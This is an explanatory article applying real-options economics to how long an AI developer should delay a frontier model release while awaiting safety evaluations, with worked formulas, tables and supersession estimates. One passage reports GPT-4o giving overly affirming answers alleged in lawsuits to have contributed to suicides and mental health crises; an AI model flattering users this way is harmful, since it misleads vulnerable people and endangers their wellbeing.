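# When an AI developer should delay a frontier release: real-options theory, pending safety evaluations and heavy-tailed gains

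## What does it mean to treat a model release as an option?

Real-options theory is the branch of economics that deals with costly decisions that a firm or government can delay but cannot easily undo, such as opening a mine or scrapping a factory. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that can build a factory this year or next has a similar right, which economists call a real option. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out the basic idea in 1974.

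Releasing an AI model can fit the same description. For example, a lab might have finished training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model near the limit of what current systems can do, and expect to profit from releasing it. The lab has commissioned a safety evaluation, perhaps of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the result is due in a few weeks. It can release the model today or wait for the result.

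OpenAI was in roughly this position in July 2025. A week before the company planned to launch an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests and gave no new date. He explained in a post, reproduced in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025), that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the weights on August 5, about three weeks late. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two of the questions its testers investigated: whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI concluded that the answer to both was no.

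### The ordinary rule and the canal

The present value of a future payment is the sum of money today that is worth as much. If a lab can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, $110 million arriving in a year has a present value of $100 million. The release value, V, is the total present value of all the future net income the lab would earn from a model if it released the model today. The release cost, I, is whatever the lab irrecoverably spends or gives up by releasing, including launch spending and the secrecy of a method that rivals can copy from the product. Training costs don't count, because the lab has already paid them and can't recover them by waiting. Net present value is V minus I, and the ordinary rule of cost-benefit analysis is to go ahead whenever it is above zero.

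McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, began with a case where that rule goes wrong. A government is planning a canal through Everglades National Park. The cost is the construction bill plus the lost value of the park for recreation. Even if the benefits slightly exceed the cost, building may be a mistake, because the damage to the ecology is permanent, whereas a government that defers the canal can still build it next year. They argued that the correct comparison is between the value of building today and the present value of being able to build at any later time. Building now uses up the option to build later, so the government should build only if benefits exceed costs by some positive amount.

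This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the safety result for now. A lab would pay $100 million to release a model whose release value today is $110 million. By next year the release value will be either $165 million, if customers have taken to such models, or $55 million, if they have lost interest, with equal chances. The average is still $110 million, and the discount rate is 10 percent.

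Releasing today has a net present value of $10 million. A lab that waits a year will release in the good case, for a gain of $65 million, and do nothing in the bad one. Since each case is equally likely, waiting has an expected gain of half of $65 million, or $29.5 million after discounting by a year. That is almost three times the value of releasing today, even though release is already profitable and the waiting lab gives up a year's income. Waiting is worth more only because it lets the lab avoid the bad case, in which a lab that released early has paid $100 million for something now worth $55 million.

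McDonald and Siegel's own figures are milder. Their example is a project with a net present value of zero, which makes it worth nothing under the ordinary rule. They assume yearly volatility of about 14 percent, a discount rate of 2 percent and no expected growth. If the owner can wait indefinitely, the right to invest is worth 25 cents for every dollar of investment cost. It is still worth 6.3 cents if the project's value is shrinking by 5 percent a year. With no shrinkage, the best time to invest under their threshold formula is when benefits reach twice the cost.

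### Uncertainty, irreversibility and freedom over timing

An option to wait has value under three conditions. The future must be uncertain, the action must be hard to reverse, and the decision-maker must be free to choose when to act. Removing any one of them from the example makes immediate release the better choice:

| Change to the example | Value of releasing today | Value of waiting a year |
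|---|---|---|
| No change | $10.0 million | $29.5 million |
| Release value is certain to stay at $110 million | $10.0 million | $9.1 million |
| The lab can withdraw the model and recover its $100 million | $30.5 million | $29.5 million |
| The lab must release today or never | $10.0 million | $0 |

If the release cost is recoverable, a lab can withdraw the model when demand collapses, giving up income worth $55 million and getting $100 million back. Being able to withdraw the model adds $20.5 million to the value of releasing today, and waiting no longer protects the lab from anything.

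A lab has freedom over timing if it sets its own launch date and a model it holds back today will still be worth releasing later. A contractual delivery date or a rival with a similar product weakens this freedom. The lab must also be willing to use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a real-options model of companies adopting AI, repeats Adner and Levinthal's 2004 warning that a sequence of decisions is a real option only where there is a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A lab that would launch whatever the evaluation found fails that test, so it would lose income by delaying and gain nothing.

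Irreversibility varies most from one release to another, and publishing a model's weights is the least reversible kind of release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Beijing group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, explains that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any later date but can never withdraw them, the same asymmetry as in the canal example. Attackers can remove the safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

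Most frontier models stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can switch them off, but doing so does not fully reverse a release. Rivals can copy a hosted model's abilities by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and switching off the original does not affect the copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs. In September 2026, a joint cybersecurity advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, described campaigns of this kind against several American developers.

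Reputation is harder to assess. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, treats AI releases as real options held by a firm whose reputation depends on noisy signals about performance and safety. The firm can issue a cheap, reversible patch or make a costlier and less reversible pivot, such as a new base model. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how long a bad release damages a developer's reputation. Lawsuits are an indirect sign of that damage. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). Retiring a model does not undo the harm to its users or end the resulting legal claims.

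GPT-4o also shows how a model becomes harder to withdraw once users depend on it. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it within days after protests. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 13 percent described reliance on the model for work, and about 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they are better evidence of why users were angry than of how many were. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months after the first attempt, by which time only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Withdrawal was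 difficult but possible throughout, so for a hosted model I should include only the part of the loss that withdrawal cannot recover.

### How the standard model describes a changing value

Working out how long to wait requires a model of how V changes over time. McDonald and Siegel assumed that a firm knows what its project is worth today but not how future news will change that value. In their basic case, V follows geometric Brownian motion (GBM), a random path without jumps whose percentage changes are independent and normally distributed. Their economic reason for this choice was that if a firm with no competitors faces demand that follows GBM, the present value of its profits does too.

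Suppose a model's release value starts the year at $100 million and the lab checks it every quarter. It rises 20 percent to $120 million, falls 10 percent to $108 million, rises 5 percent to $113.4 million and falls 25 percent to about $85 million. Each percentage applies to the value at the time, so the final fall removes about $28 million, while a 25 percent fall at the start of the year would have removed $25 million. The first three percentage changes don't help to predict the fourth.

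Because the changes multiply, their logarithms add. A sum of independent normal quantities is also normal, so the logarithm of V at any future date has a normal distribution (a bell curve), and V has a lognormal distribution. The spread depends on volatility, σ, which is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of V. If σ is 50 percent, V starts at $100 million and its logarithm has no trend, then after a year V is equally likely to be above or below $100 million and has about a two-in-three chance of being between $61 million and $165 million. That range extends further above the starting value than below it, but very large gains are rare. The chance that V grows at least tenfold in that year is about two in a million.

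Two features of such a path matter for AI releases. The first is that V never becomes negative, because repeated percentage cuts never take a positive number below zero. A lab that never releases therefore loses at most the chance of income. The path cannot represent a model whose release would cost the lab more in damages than it earned in revenue.

V also changes continuously. As it falls from $120 million to $108 million, it passes through every value in between, so a lab that is watching can act at whatever level it has chosen. In practice, a failed evaluation or a rival's overnight launch of a better product can lower V before the lab has a chance to act. McDonald and Siegel allowed for one kind of jump in a separate version of their model, in which V drops to zero at a random moment and the option becomes worthless. Their example was an innovator who is still waiting to launch when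 somebody else introduces a more sophisticated or cheaper version.

### Market value, safety and the next model

A lab deciding whether to release a model is usually unsure of several things, including what the market will pay. Demand, prices and computing costs keep shifting. News about them arrives continually, mostly in small amounts, and never resolves the uncertainty permanently. McDonald and Siegel built the standard model for this kind of uncertainty, in which V is the market value of a claim on a project's future cash flows.

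Uncertainty about the model's safety is different because waiting alone does not resolve it. If the finished model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could do so before anyone tested it, and someone has to run an evaluation to find out. The result arrives all at once, on a roughly known date, and may wrongly indicate that the model is safe or unsafe. It can also change the release value in a single step, which geometric Brownian motion (GBM) rules out. A lab waiting for the result does not know what a release today is worth, although the standard model assumes it does.

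The capability of the next model is uncertain too. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company that adopts AI now pays a cost it cannot recover and benefits from only a share of later progress. If capability rises from 100 today to 150 next year and the company gets 40 percent of that gain, it ends up at 120. A company that waits sees the new level before it pays. Waiting is riskier for the lab selling the model, because the launch that reveals how good the next model is may also make the model it held back obsolete.

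If we fold all of this into one large σ, the lab would release as soon as demand had grown enough, whether or not anyone had finished the safety test. The lab would still appear cautious, because in the standard model with risk-neutral investors, a higher σ raises the value that V must reach before release.

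## How far above break-even should a release be before a lab goes ahead?

In McDonald and Siegel's model, a lab goes ahead when the release is worth at least a certain multiple of its cost. The multiple can be calculated from the discount rate, how fast the release's value grows, how much that value fluctuates and how soon something better is likely to replace the product. The ordinary break-even rule uses a multiple of 1, but the model's multiple is higher whenever the future value is uncertain.

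### Deriving the threshold

In symbols, geometric Brownian motion is

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here dV is the change in release value, V, over a very short time, dt. The term αV dt is the expected change, where α is the expected growth rate per year. The term σV dz is the unexpected change, where dz is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt. If V is $110 million, α is zero and σ is 40 percent, V typically moves up or down by about 2.1 percent, or $2.3 million, in one day.

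Let F(V) be the value to a lab of its unused right to release the model. The model earns nothing while the lab waits, so the lab's only return comes from increases in F. If the lab discounts the future at rate ρ, F must rise by ρF a year on average.

The average rise in F depends on volatility as well as growth. A lab can decline to release after bad news, so F curves upward, and a good surprise adds more to F than an equally large bad surprise removes. Itô's lemma, the rule of calculus for functions of random paths, gives the size of this effect as ½σ²V²F″, where F″ is the curvature of F. Growth contributes αVF′, where F′ is the slope. Together they must equal ρF:

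½σ²V²F″ + αVF′ − ρF = 0

A power of V solves this equation. If F = A·V^β, every term is a multiple of A·V^β, which cancels and leaves

½σ²β(β−1) + αβ − ρ = 0

When α is below ρ, this quadratic has one root above 1 and one below 0. β is the larger root, because the negative one would make the right to release enormously valuable as V approached zero, even though a model whose value reaches zero on this kind of path never recovers. With ρ at 10 percent, α at zero and σ at 40 percent, β is about 1.725.

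That leaves the constant A and the release threshold, V*. Two conditions determine them.

Value matching means that at the threshold V*, the right to release is worth exactly what the lab gains by releasing, so A·V*^β = V* − I. If the right were worth more, the lab would wait.

Smooth pasting means that the curve A·V^β and the straight line V − I also have the same slope at the threshold, so βA·V*^(β−1) = 1. Each threshold the lab might choose gives a different A, and a larger A makes the right more valuable at every level of V. If the curve crosses the line at an angle, a different threshold would give a higher curve that still meets the line. The highest such curve only touches the line, so their slopes are equal at that point.

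Combining the two conditions gives V* = β(V* − I), or

V* = I·β/(β−1)

With β at 1.725, the threshold multiple is 2.38, so a lab whose release costs $100 million should wait until the model is worth $238 million. If the model is worth $110 million today, the right to wait is worth about $36 million, while releasing now would gain the lab $10 million.

The threshold stays the same over time because the option never expires, so a lab that has waited a year faces the same problem as on the first day. McDonald and Siegel could not find a formula for an option with a known expiry date, but they showed that its threshold must equal the cost on the last day, since the lab has nothing left to wait for.

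When α is zero and σ² equals ρ, β and the multiple are both 2. This is the source of the twice-the-cost rule that McDonald and Siegel emphasized in the version they published in 1986. The 1982 paper tabulates other cases. With the same 2 percent discount rate and no expected growth, the multiple rises to 4.27 when σ is 32 percent. For comparison, McDonald and Siegel put stock market volatility at 20 percent. Even a firm that expects its project to lose value at 25 percent a year should wait until the project is worth 20 percent more than it costs when σ is 32 percent.

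### Why growth must be slower than the discount rate

The formula works only if α is below ρ. Suppose V grew by 10 percent a year on average and the discount rate were also 10 percent. A lab that postponed its $110 million release for a year would expect the model to be worth $121 million by then, which has a present value of $110 million. The $100 million cost, paid a year later, would have a present value of $91 million. Postponing would therefore raise the expected gain from $10 million to $19 million. The lab would face the same comparison a year later and postpone again, so it would never release.

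Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the condition by comparing a project to a share that pays dividends. Someone who holds a call option on the share doesn't receive the dividends, and without dividends they would have no reason to exercise the option before it expired. The project's equivalent of the dividend rate is the gap ρ − α, the yearly income, as a fraction of V, that the owner gives up by waiting. When the gap is very large, waiting gives up so much income that the ordinary break-even rule is nearly right.

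Greater uncertainty raises both the value of the option to invest and the threshold for investing, so a firm can become more valuable while investing less. Pindyck thought this helped explain the oil industry in the mid-1980s, when prices fell but became harder to predict. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

### The threshold as a price markup

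*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) derives the same threshold without valuing an option, by treating the firm as if it were setting a price. A shop that raises its price earns more on each sale but sells less. Similarly, a firm that raises its investment threshold earns a larger net benefit, V* − I, but probably later, so it must discount the benefit more heavily. The threshold corresponds to the price, the investment cost to the cost of making the product, and the expected discount factor to the quantity sold.

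For a model worth $110 million today, with a cost of $100 million and the same 10 percent discount rate and 40 percent volatility, the trade-off is:

| Threshold the lab chooses | Gain on release | Present value of $1 received on release | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $50 million | $0.59 | $29 million |
| $238 million | $138 million | $0.26 | $36 million |
| $350 million | $250 million | $0.14 | $34 million |

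The elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in sales after a 1 percent price rise. A monopolist's best margin, as a share of the price, is 1 divided by that elasticity. Under GBM, the discount factor has a constant elasticity of β with respect to the threshold, so the best margin is 1/β of the threshold. With β at 1.725, that is 58 percent, or a $138 million gain on a $238 million threshold.

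The constant percentage follows from assuming GBM. Dixit and colleagues also analysed a value that tends to return to a normal level, as demand for a durable good might once most buyers have one. With a discount rate of 5 percent and volatility of 20 percent, the elasticity under GBM is 2.16 at every value. In their mean-reverting example, it is 1.4 at the normal level and 8.54 at twice that level. A lab that suspects a burst of enthusiasm is temporary should accept a much smaller margin when V is unusually high, because V is unlikely to rise further.

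### When a newer model can make the release worthless

So far, V has moved only in small steps. McDonald and Siegel also considered a version of their model in which V can suddenly drop to zero, at a constant rate λ. For an AI lab, λ is the supersession rate, the rate at which a rival or newer model makes the unreleased model worthless. If λ is 1 per year, this happens after a year on average, and the unreleased model has a 37 percent chance of surviving a full year.

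Suppose the lab would gain $1 by releasing after T years. Discounting reduces the present value of that dollar to e^(−ρT). The lab receives it only if nothing has superseded the model by then, which has probability e^(−λT). The expected present value is the product, e^(−(ρ+λ)T), the same as if the discount rate were ρ + λ. The quadratic therefore changes only by replacing ρ with ρ + λ, and growth must now be slower than ρ + λ. This makes the option less valuable and lowers the threshold.

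The risk of ruin has the opposite effect with options on shares, as Robert Merton showed in the 1970s. Investors will hold a share that might collapse only if it grows faster while it survives, and that faster growth benefits the option holder. A lab holding an unreleased model gets no faster growth to compensate for the risk.

These are the threshold multiples for a discount rate of 10 percent and no expected growth:

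| Supersession rate (λ) | Average time to supersession | σ = 20% | σ = 40% | σ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1.56 | 2.38 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 4 months | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| 7.5 | 7 weeks | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

If supersession takes a year on average, most of the required margin disappears. At 40 percent volatility, the threshold for a release costing $100 million falls from $238 million to $131 million. For the model worth $110 million today, releasing immediately is worth $10 million, and the value of waiting falls from $36 million to about $15 million. If supersession takes four months on average, waiting is worth $11.2 million, and at seven weeks it is worth only about $26,000 more than releasing immediately.

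### How long a frontier model keeps its lead

A rate of once a year would have been about right for GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability, and GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led it after that, up to June 2026, but none for as long as 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro took first place, the lead changed hands 16 times in 784 days. That is once every 49 days, or a λ of about 7.5 per year if losing first place makes a model worthless.

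Losing first place is usually much less serious than that. Epoch AI counts any improvement in the top score, including some within the margin of error. Some leads also end because the same lab releases a better model, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini after 96 days in the lead. Models just behind the leader can still sell. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55 on its index, differences that many customers would hardly notice.

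Data on customers suggest a slower but still rapid loss of value. The investor Tunguz (2026) puts the average lead at 41 days, but finds that models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40 percent of their customers in the fifth month. At a constant rate of loss, that corresponds to a λ between roughly 2 and 6. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that the web-hosting company Vercel found a half-life of six weeks for AI models, which corresponds to a λ of 6. These figures describe models that already had customers. A lab that holds its model back must later win customers from whatever model is then newest, so the figures probably make waiting look safer than it is.

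According to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months, from August to December 2025, and the company earned about $6 billion from all its products in that time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The paper compares frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", whose owner must earn back its value before a competitor or successor makes it obsolete. A four-month life corresponds to a λ of 3.

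The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a similar figure. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a developer will find it hard to charge much for its own. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If a model lost all its value once an open-weight model matched it, λ would be between 2 and 4.

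A λ of 2 to 4 therefore seems more realistic for a frontier model than either 1 or 7.5. The threshold multiple is then between 1.15 and 1.22 at 40 percent volatility, and between 1.32 and 1.47 at 80 percent. With λ at 3 and no expected growth, the multiple would reach McDonald and Siegel's 2 only if volatility were 176 percent, a level at which a sixfold rise or fall in value within a year would not be unusual.

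A constant λ is still a rough approximation. If a leading model were equally likely to be superseded every day, the average lead would be about 44 percent longer than the median, but in Epoch AI's data the two are almost equal. Leads are therefore more regular than the formula implies, and a lab that knows when its rivals usually launch could make a better estimate than a constant rate gives. The formula also assumes that the lab's actions don't affect λ, but a rival might speed up or slow down in response to them.

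### What a lab could estimate

A lab can estimate its release cost fairly well, apart from the value of secrets that rivals could learn from the product. It can forecast release value from earlier launches, trial customers and the prices of similar models. Its own records are much better for this than public data. Sevilla and colleagues had no figures for individual models, so they had to use OpenAI's company-wide revenue. A lab can estimate λ by combining public release dates with its own data on how quickly customers leave.

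The discount rate is harder to justify. If some traded asset rises and falls with V, a lab can infer a suitable rate from that asset's price. Without such an asset, Pindyck notes, no theory gives the correct rate. His example is a new product unrelated to any existing one. Shares in AI companies might serve as a rough substitute, but they reflect the prospects of all a company's future models, not just the one awaiting release.

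Volatility (σ) may be impossible to measure, because an unreleased model has no price history. Rapid supersession makes errors in σ and the discount rate (ρ) less important. Raising σ from 40 to 80 percent increases the multiple from 2.38 to 5 with no supersession, but only from 1.17 to 1.38 when the supersession rate (λ) is 3. At that rate, with σ at 40 percent, raising ρ from 10 to 30 percent changes the multiple by less than 0.01.

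An error in α matters more. Sevilla and colleagues report that OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year. If the value of one unreleased model grew that fast, α would be about 110 percent, far above any ordinary discount rate, and a lab that saw no risk of supersession would never release. With λ at 3 and σ at 40 percent, the formula gives a finite multiple again, but the multiple rises from 1.17 to 1.65. A single model is unlikely to grow like that, since much of a lab's revenue growth comes from replacing old models with better ones. α is the growth rate of a fixed model's value in the months before anything supersedes it, and a lab has few past cases from which to estimate that.

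### No release date and no safety test

The rule gives the lab a value at which to release the model, but no release date. McDonald and Siegel point out that if α is less than half of σ², V may never reach the threshold. With no expected growth and no supersession, a model worth $110 million has a 46 percent chance (110 divided by 238) of ever reaching the $238 million threshold. If supersession comes once a year on average and σ is 40 percent, the model has a 49 percent chance of reaching the lower threshold of $131 million before it is superseded. A lab that applied the rule to many such models would never release about half of them.

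The rule also contains no safety test. With λ at 3, σ at 40 percent and a release cost of $100 million, the threshold is $117 million. Under this rule, a lab should release a model worth $150 million today even if the result of a biological-weapons evaluation is due tomorrow, and should hold back a model worth $110 million even if it has passed every test. The lab could lower its estimate of V to allow for the lawsuits and lost customers that an unsafe model might bring, but the formula would still not include the value of waiting for the evaluation result.

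## How long is it worth waiting for a pending safety evaluation?

The longest worthwhile wait depends on how likely the model is to be unsafe, how much the lab would lose by releasing an unsafe model, how quickly it loses income while waiting, and how often the test gives the wrong result. A lab can combine these in a short formula. The formula leaves out volatility (σ) because σ measures continuous changes in demand, while a test result arrives all at once.

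### Why a higher σ cannot stand in for a test

Under geometric Brownian motion (GBM), a lab learns a little more each day it waits. A 30-day evaluation instead gives its result all at once on day 30. A lab that gives up after 29 days has delayed its release for almost the whole period and learned nothing, and after day 30 it has no reason to wait any longer.

A lab might still try to account for the test by doubling σ from 40 to 80 percent. With a supersession rate (λ) of 3, this raises the previous section's $117 million threshold to $138 million, so the lab would still release the $150 million model. It would hold back a model worth $125 million, but if that model later failed the test, a rise in demand could still lift its value above the threshold.

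Murto (2004), in *Valuing Options to Learn*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. In his example, an oil company owns an undeveloped field. The oil price changes every day, but the amount of oil in the ground is fixed, and the company can discover it only by paying for exploratory drilling. In his model, a project earns θx − I, where x follows geometric Brownian motion, like the oil price, and θ is the project's unknown quality. Before drilling, the company considers every value of θ from 0 to 2 equally likely.

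He sets the investment cost at 1, the drilling cost at 0.1, the discount rate at 5 percent and σ at 15 percent, with no growth. A company that can't drill should invest when x reaches 1.6. A company that can drill should do so when x reaches about 1.25, then invest immediately if θ is above about 1.28, which has a 36 percent chance. Otherwise it should wait for x to rise further. The option to drill therefore leads the company to invest earlier in good projects and later in poor ones.

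When Murto raised σ, the volatility of x, the option to invest gained value but the option to learn lost value. His explanation is that when x fluctuates a lot, investing at slightly the wrong time matters less, so information that improves the timing is less valuable. A lab that raised σ to represent a pending evaluation would therefore lower its estimate of the evaluation's value.

Drilling in this model costs money but takes no time. For a lab waiting for a result, time is usually the main cost.

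### The value of deciding later

Economists worked out the value of this kind of information before they applied GBM to investment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year studied the irreversible development of natural land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version of the problem, which has two periods. The owner can develop the land now, later or never, and learns the future benefits, θ, at the start of the second period.

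B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, and the first number in brackets is 1 if the land is developed and 0 if it is not. E means the expected value. The owner has three possible payoffs:

- Developing now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Preserving now and choosing after learning θ: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- Preserving now and choosing without learning θ: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

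The second payoff is never below the third, because an owner who knows θ can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it. Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value.

The same comparison works for a lab. In an invented example, a model has a 95 percent chance of being safe. Releasing it would gain the lab $100 million if it is safe and lose $500 million if it is not. Without a test, the lab should release, for an expected gain of $70 million. With a perfect test, it would release the model only if it were safe, for an expected gain of $95 million. The test result is therefore worth $25 million, the expected loss the lab avoids.

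Attanasi and Montesano (2010) point out in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* that this result depends on several assumptions. Henry allowed only full development or none. Arrow and Fisher allowed any amount but assumed that benefits rose in proportion to the amount developed, so the best choice was still all or nothing. Both papers also assume that the owner is certain to learn just by letting time pass. If a lab could discover a fault only by putting the model into use, it would learn nothing by delaying the release.

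### The rule for a perfect test

Let p be the chance that the model is safe, G the lab's net gain from releasing a safe model, and L its net loss from releasing an unsafe one. As before, delay reduces the gain at a rate k, the sum of the discount rate and the supersession rate, so a gain of G after T years is worth Ge^(−kT) today.

Releasing now has an expected value of pG − (1−p)L. Waiting T years for a perfect result, and releasing only if the model is safe, has an expected value of pGe^(−kT). Waiting is better if

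(1−p)L > pG(1 − e^(−kT))

The left side is the expected loss that the test prevents. The right side is the expected income that the delay costs. Solving for T gives the longest worthwhile wait:

T = −(1/k) ln[1 − (1−p)L/(pG)]

In the example, (1−p)L is $25 million and pG is $95 million. With a discount rate of 10 percent and supersession once a year on average, k is 1.1 and the longest worthwhile wait is about 101 days. If the result is due in 30 days, waiting is worth $86.8 million, compared with $70 million for releasing now.

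The faster a model is superseded, the shorter the limit, in proportion. At a λ of 3, which is more realistic for a frontier model, k is 3.1 and the limit is about 36 days.

The formula leaves out changes in demand, but over a few weeks this makes little difference. For the $110 million model in the previous section, with λ at 3, waiting for better demand was worth only $1.2 million more than releasing immediately.

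The chance that the model is unsafe matters much more. With k at 1.1, a lab that is 99 percent sure its model is safe should wait no more than 17 days, while one that is 90 percent sure should wait up to 269 days. If the lab is less than five-sixths sure, releasing without a test would lose money on average, so there is no limit to the wait. A larger loss from an unsafe release, L, also justifies a longer wait. Raising L from $500 million to $1 billion raises the limit from 101 days to 248. A lab will rarely know L to within a factor of two, so it should treat its answer as a range of months. L includes only the lab's own losses, and counting harm to other people would lengthen the wait.

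G and L affect the limit only through their ratio, so if a more capable AI model doubles both, the lab should wait just as long as before. In the standard model, by contrast, a large enough rise in value always leads to release.

### When the date is uncertain

Evaluations often run late. A lab might wait 60 days for a result and then learn that the evaluation needs another 60. The lab can't recover the first 60 days, and 60 more is within the 101-day limit, so it should keep waiting. But if it had known at the start that the evaluation would take 120 days, it should have released the model immediately. If evaluators repeatedly underestimate how long they need, a lab could make a series of sensible extensions and still wait much too long.

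Expecting an evaluation result sooner can also be a reason to delay a release. *News About News* (Drazen and Sakellaris, 1999) showed that firms invest less today when they hear that information may arrive sooner, even though earlier information makes the project more valuable. In the example, a lab that expects the result in 150 days should release at once, but it should hold the model back if the evaluators then promise the result within 60 days.

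A test may also finish on time but be inconclusive. Attanasi and Montesano allow for this by assuming that information arrives only with some probability. If the lab's evaluation has a 50% chance of being inconclusive, and the lab will release anyway in that case, the limit falls from 101 days to about 55.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. It also distinguishes quasi-option value from the real-option value used in the investment literature, citing a 2014 paper by Christian Traeger. Fisher had argued that the two were formally equivalent, but his algebra cancels the first-period benefits, which is valid only if holding back would be the better first step even without the information.

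That condition fails in the example, where a lab with no test would release immediately. If the result is due in 30 days, the information has a present value of $22.8 million. But waiting also delays an expected gain of $70 million by 30 days, which costs the lab $6 million, so the right to postpone is worth only $16.8 million. The $16.8 million is the relevant figure for choosing when to release.

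### Why only bad news counts

Ben Bernanke reached a rule of the same form while trying to explain why investment rises and falls so sharply over the business cycle. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), he treats the timing of an investment as a trade-off between the extra returns from committing early and the information gained by waiting. In his 1980 working paper of the same title, he says that a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will prove a mistake times the expected size of that mistake.

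The published version calls this the "bad news principle". According to *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004), willingness to invest now, for a given current return, depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. Potential good news doesn't matter, because a firm that has already invested will benefit from it too.

If a safe model were equally likely to be worth $50 million or $150 million, instead of a certain $100 million, the lab's limit would still be 101 days, because it would release a safe model either way. An evaluation that could only show how good a model is, and could never lead the lab to hold it back, would not justify any delay.

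In Bernanke's model, delay raises the cost of building the project, and that increase doesn't depend on the returns. A lab that delays instead loses a share of its gain, so if the average value of a safe model rises, the lab should wait for less time.

The principle also holds in models where profits move up and down in many small steps. Maoz showed that changes confined to profits above the investment threshold do not move the threshold. For example, a government cap on a firm's highest profits could make the project less valuable without changing when the firm should invest. Raising σ increases the chances of both good and bad news, but only the bad news raises the threshold.

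In Bernanke's framework, uncertainty that nobody expects to reduce soon has no effect on the timing of an investment. For instance, a lab may worry that its model will slowly erode users' judgment over a decade. If no evaluation can settle that question in the coming months, the risk lowers the expected value of releasing and may justify never releasing, but it gives the lab no reason to wait a month and then release.

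### Tests that make mistakes

Let m be the chance that an unsafe model passes (a false pass), and a the chance that a safe model fails (a false alarm). A lab that waits and releases only after a pass has an expected value of

e^(−kT)[p(1−a)G − (1−p)mL]

If the test passes 40 percent of unsafe models and fails 5 percent of safe ones, the part in square brackets is $90.25 million minus $10 million, or $80.25 million. The test prevents $15 million of the $25 million expected loss but costs the lab $4.75 million in gains from safe models that fail. The benefit over releasing now is therefore $10.25 million, not counting the cost of delay, and the longest worthwhile wait falls to about 45 days.

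The table gives the limits for other error rates, with p at 95 percent, G at $100 million and L at $500 million:

| False passes | False alarms | Longest wait, λ = 1 | Longest wait, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 101 days | 36 days |
| 0% | 5% | 84 days | 30 days |
| 40% | 0% | 64 days | 23 days |
| 40% | 5% | 45 days | 16 days |
| 40% | 10% | 25 days | 9 days |
| 70% | 5% | 13 days | 5 days |
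| 40% | 16% or more | None | None |

For this lab, an extra percentage point of false alarms adds almost four times as much expected loss as an extra point of false passes. The loss from releasing an unsafe model is five times the loss from holding back a safe one, but safe models are 19 times as common as unsafe ones.

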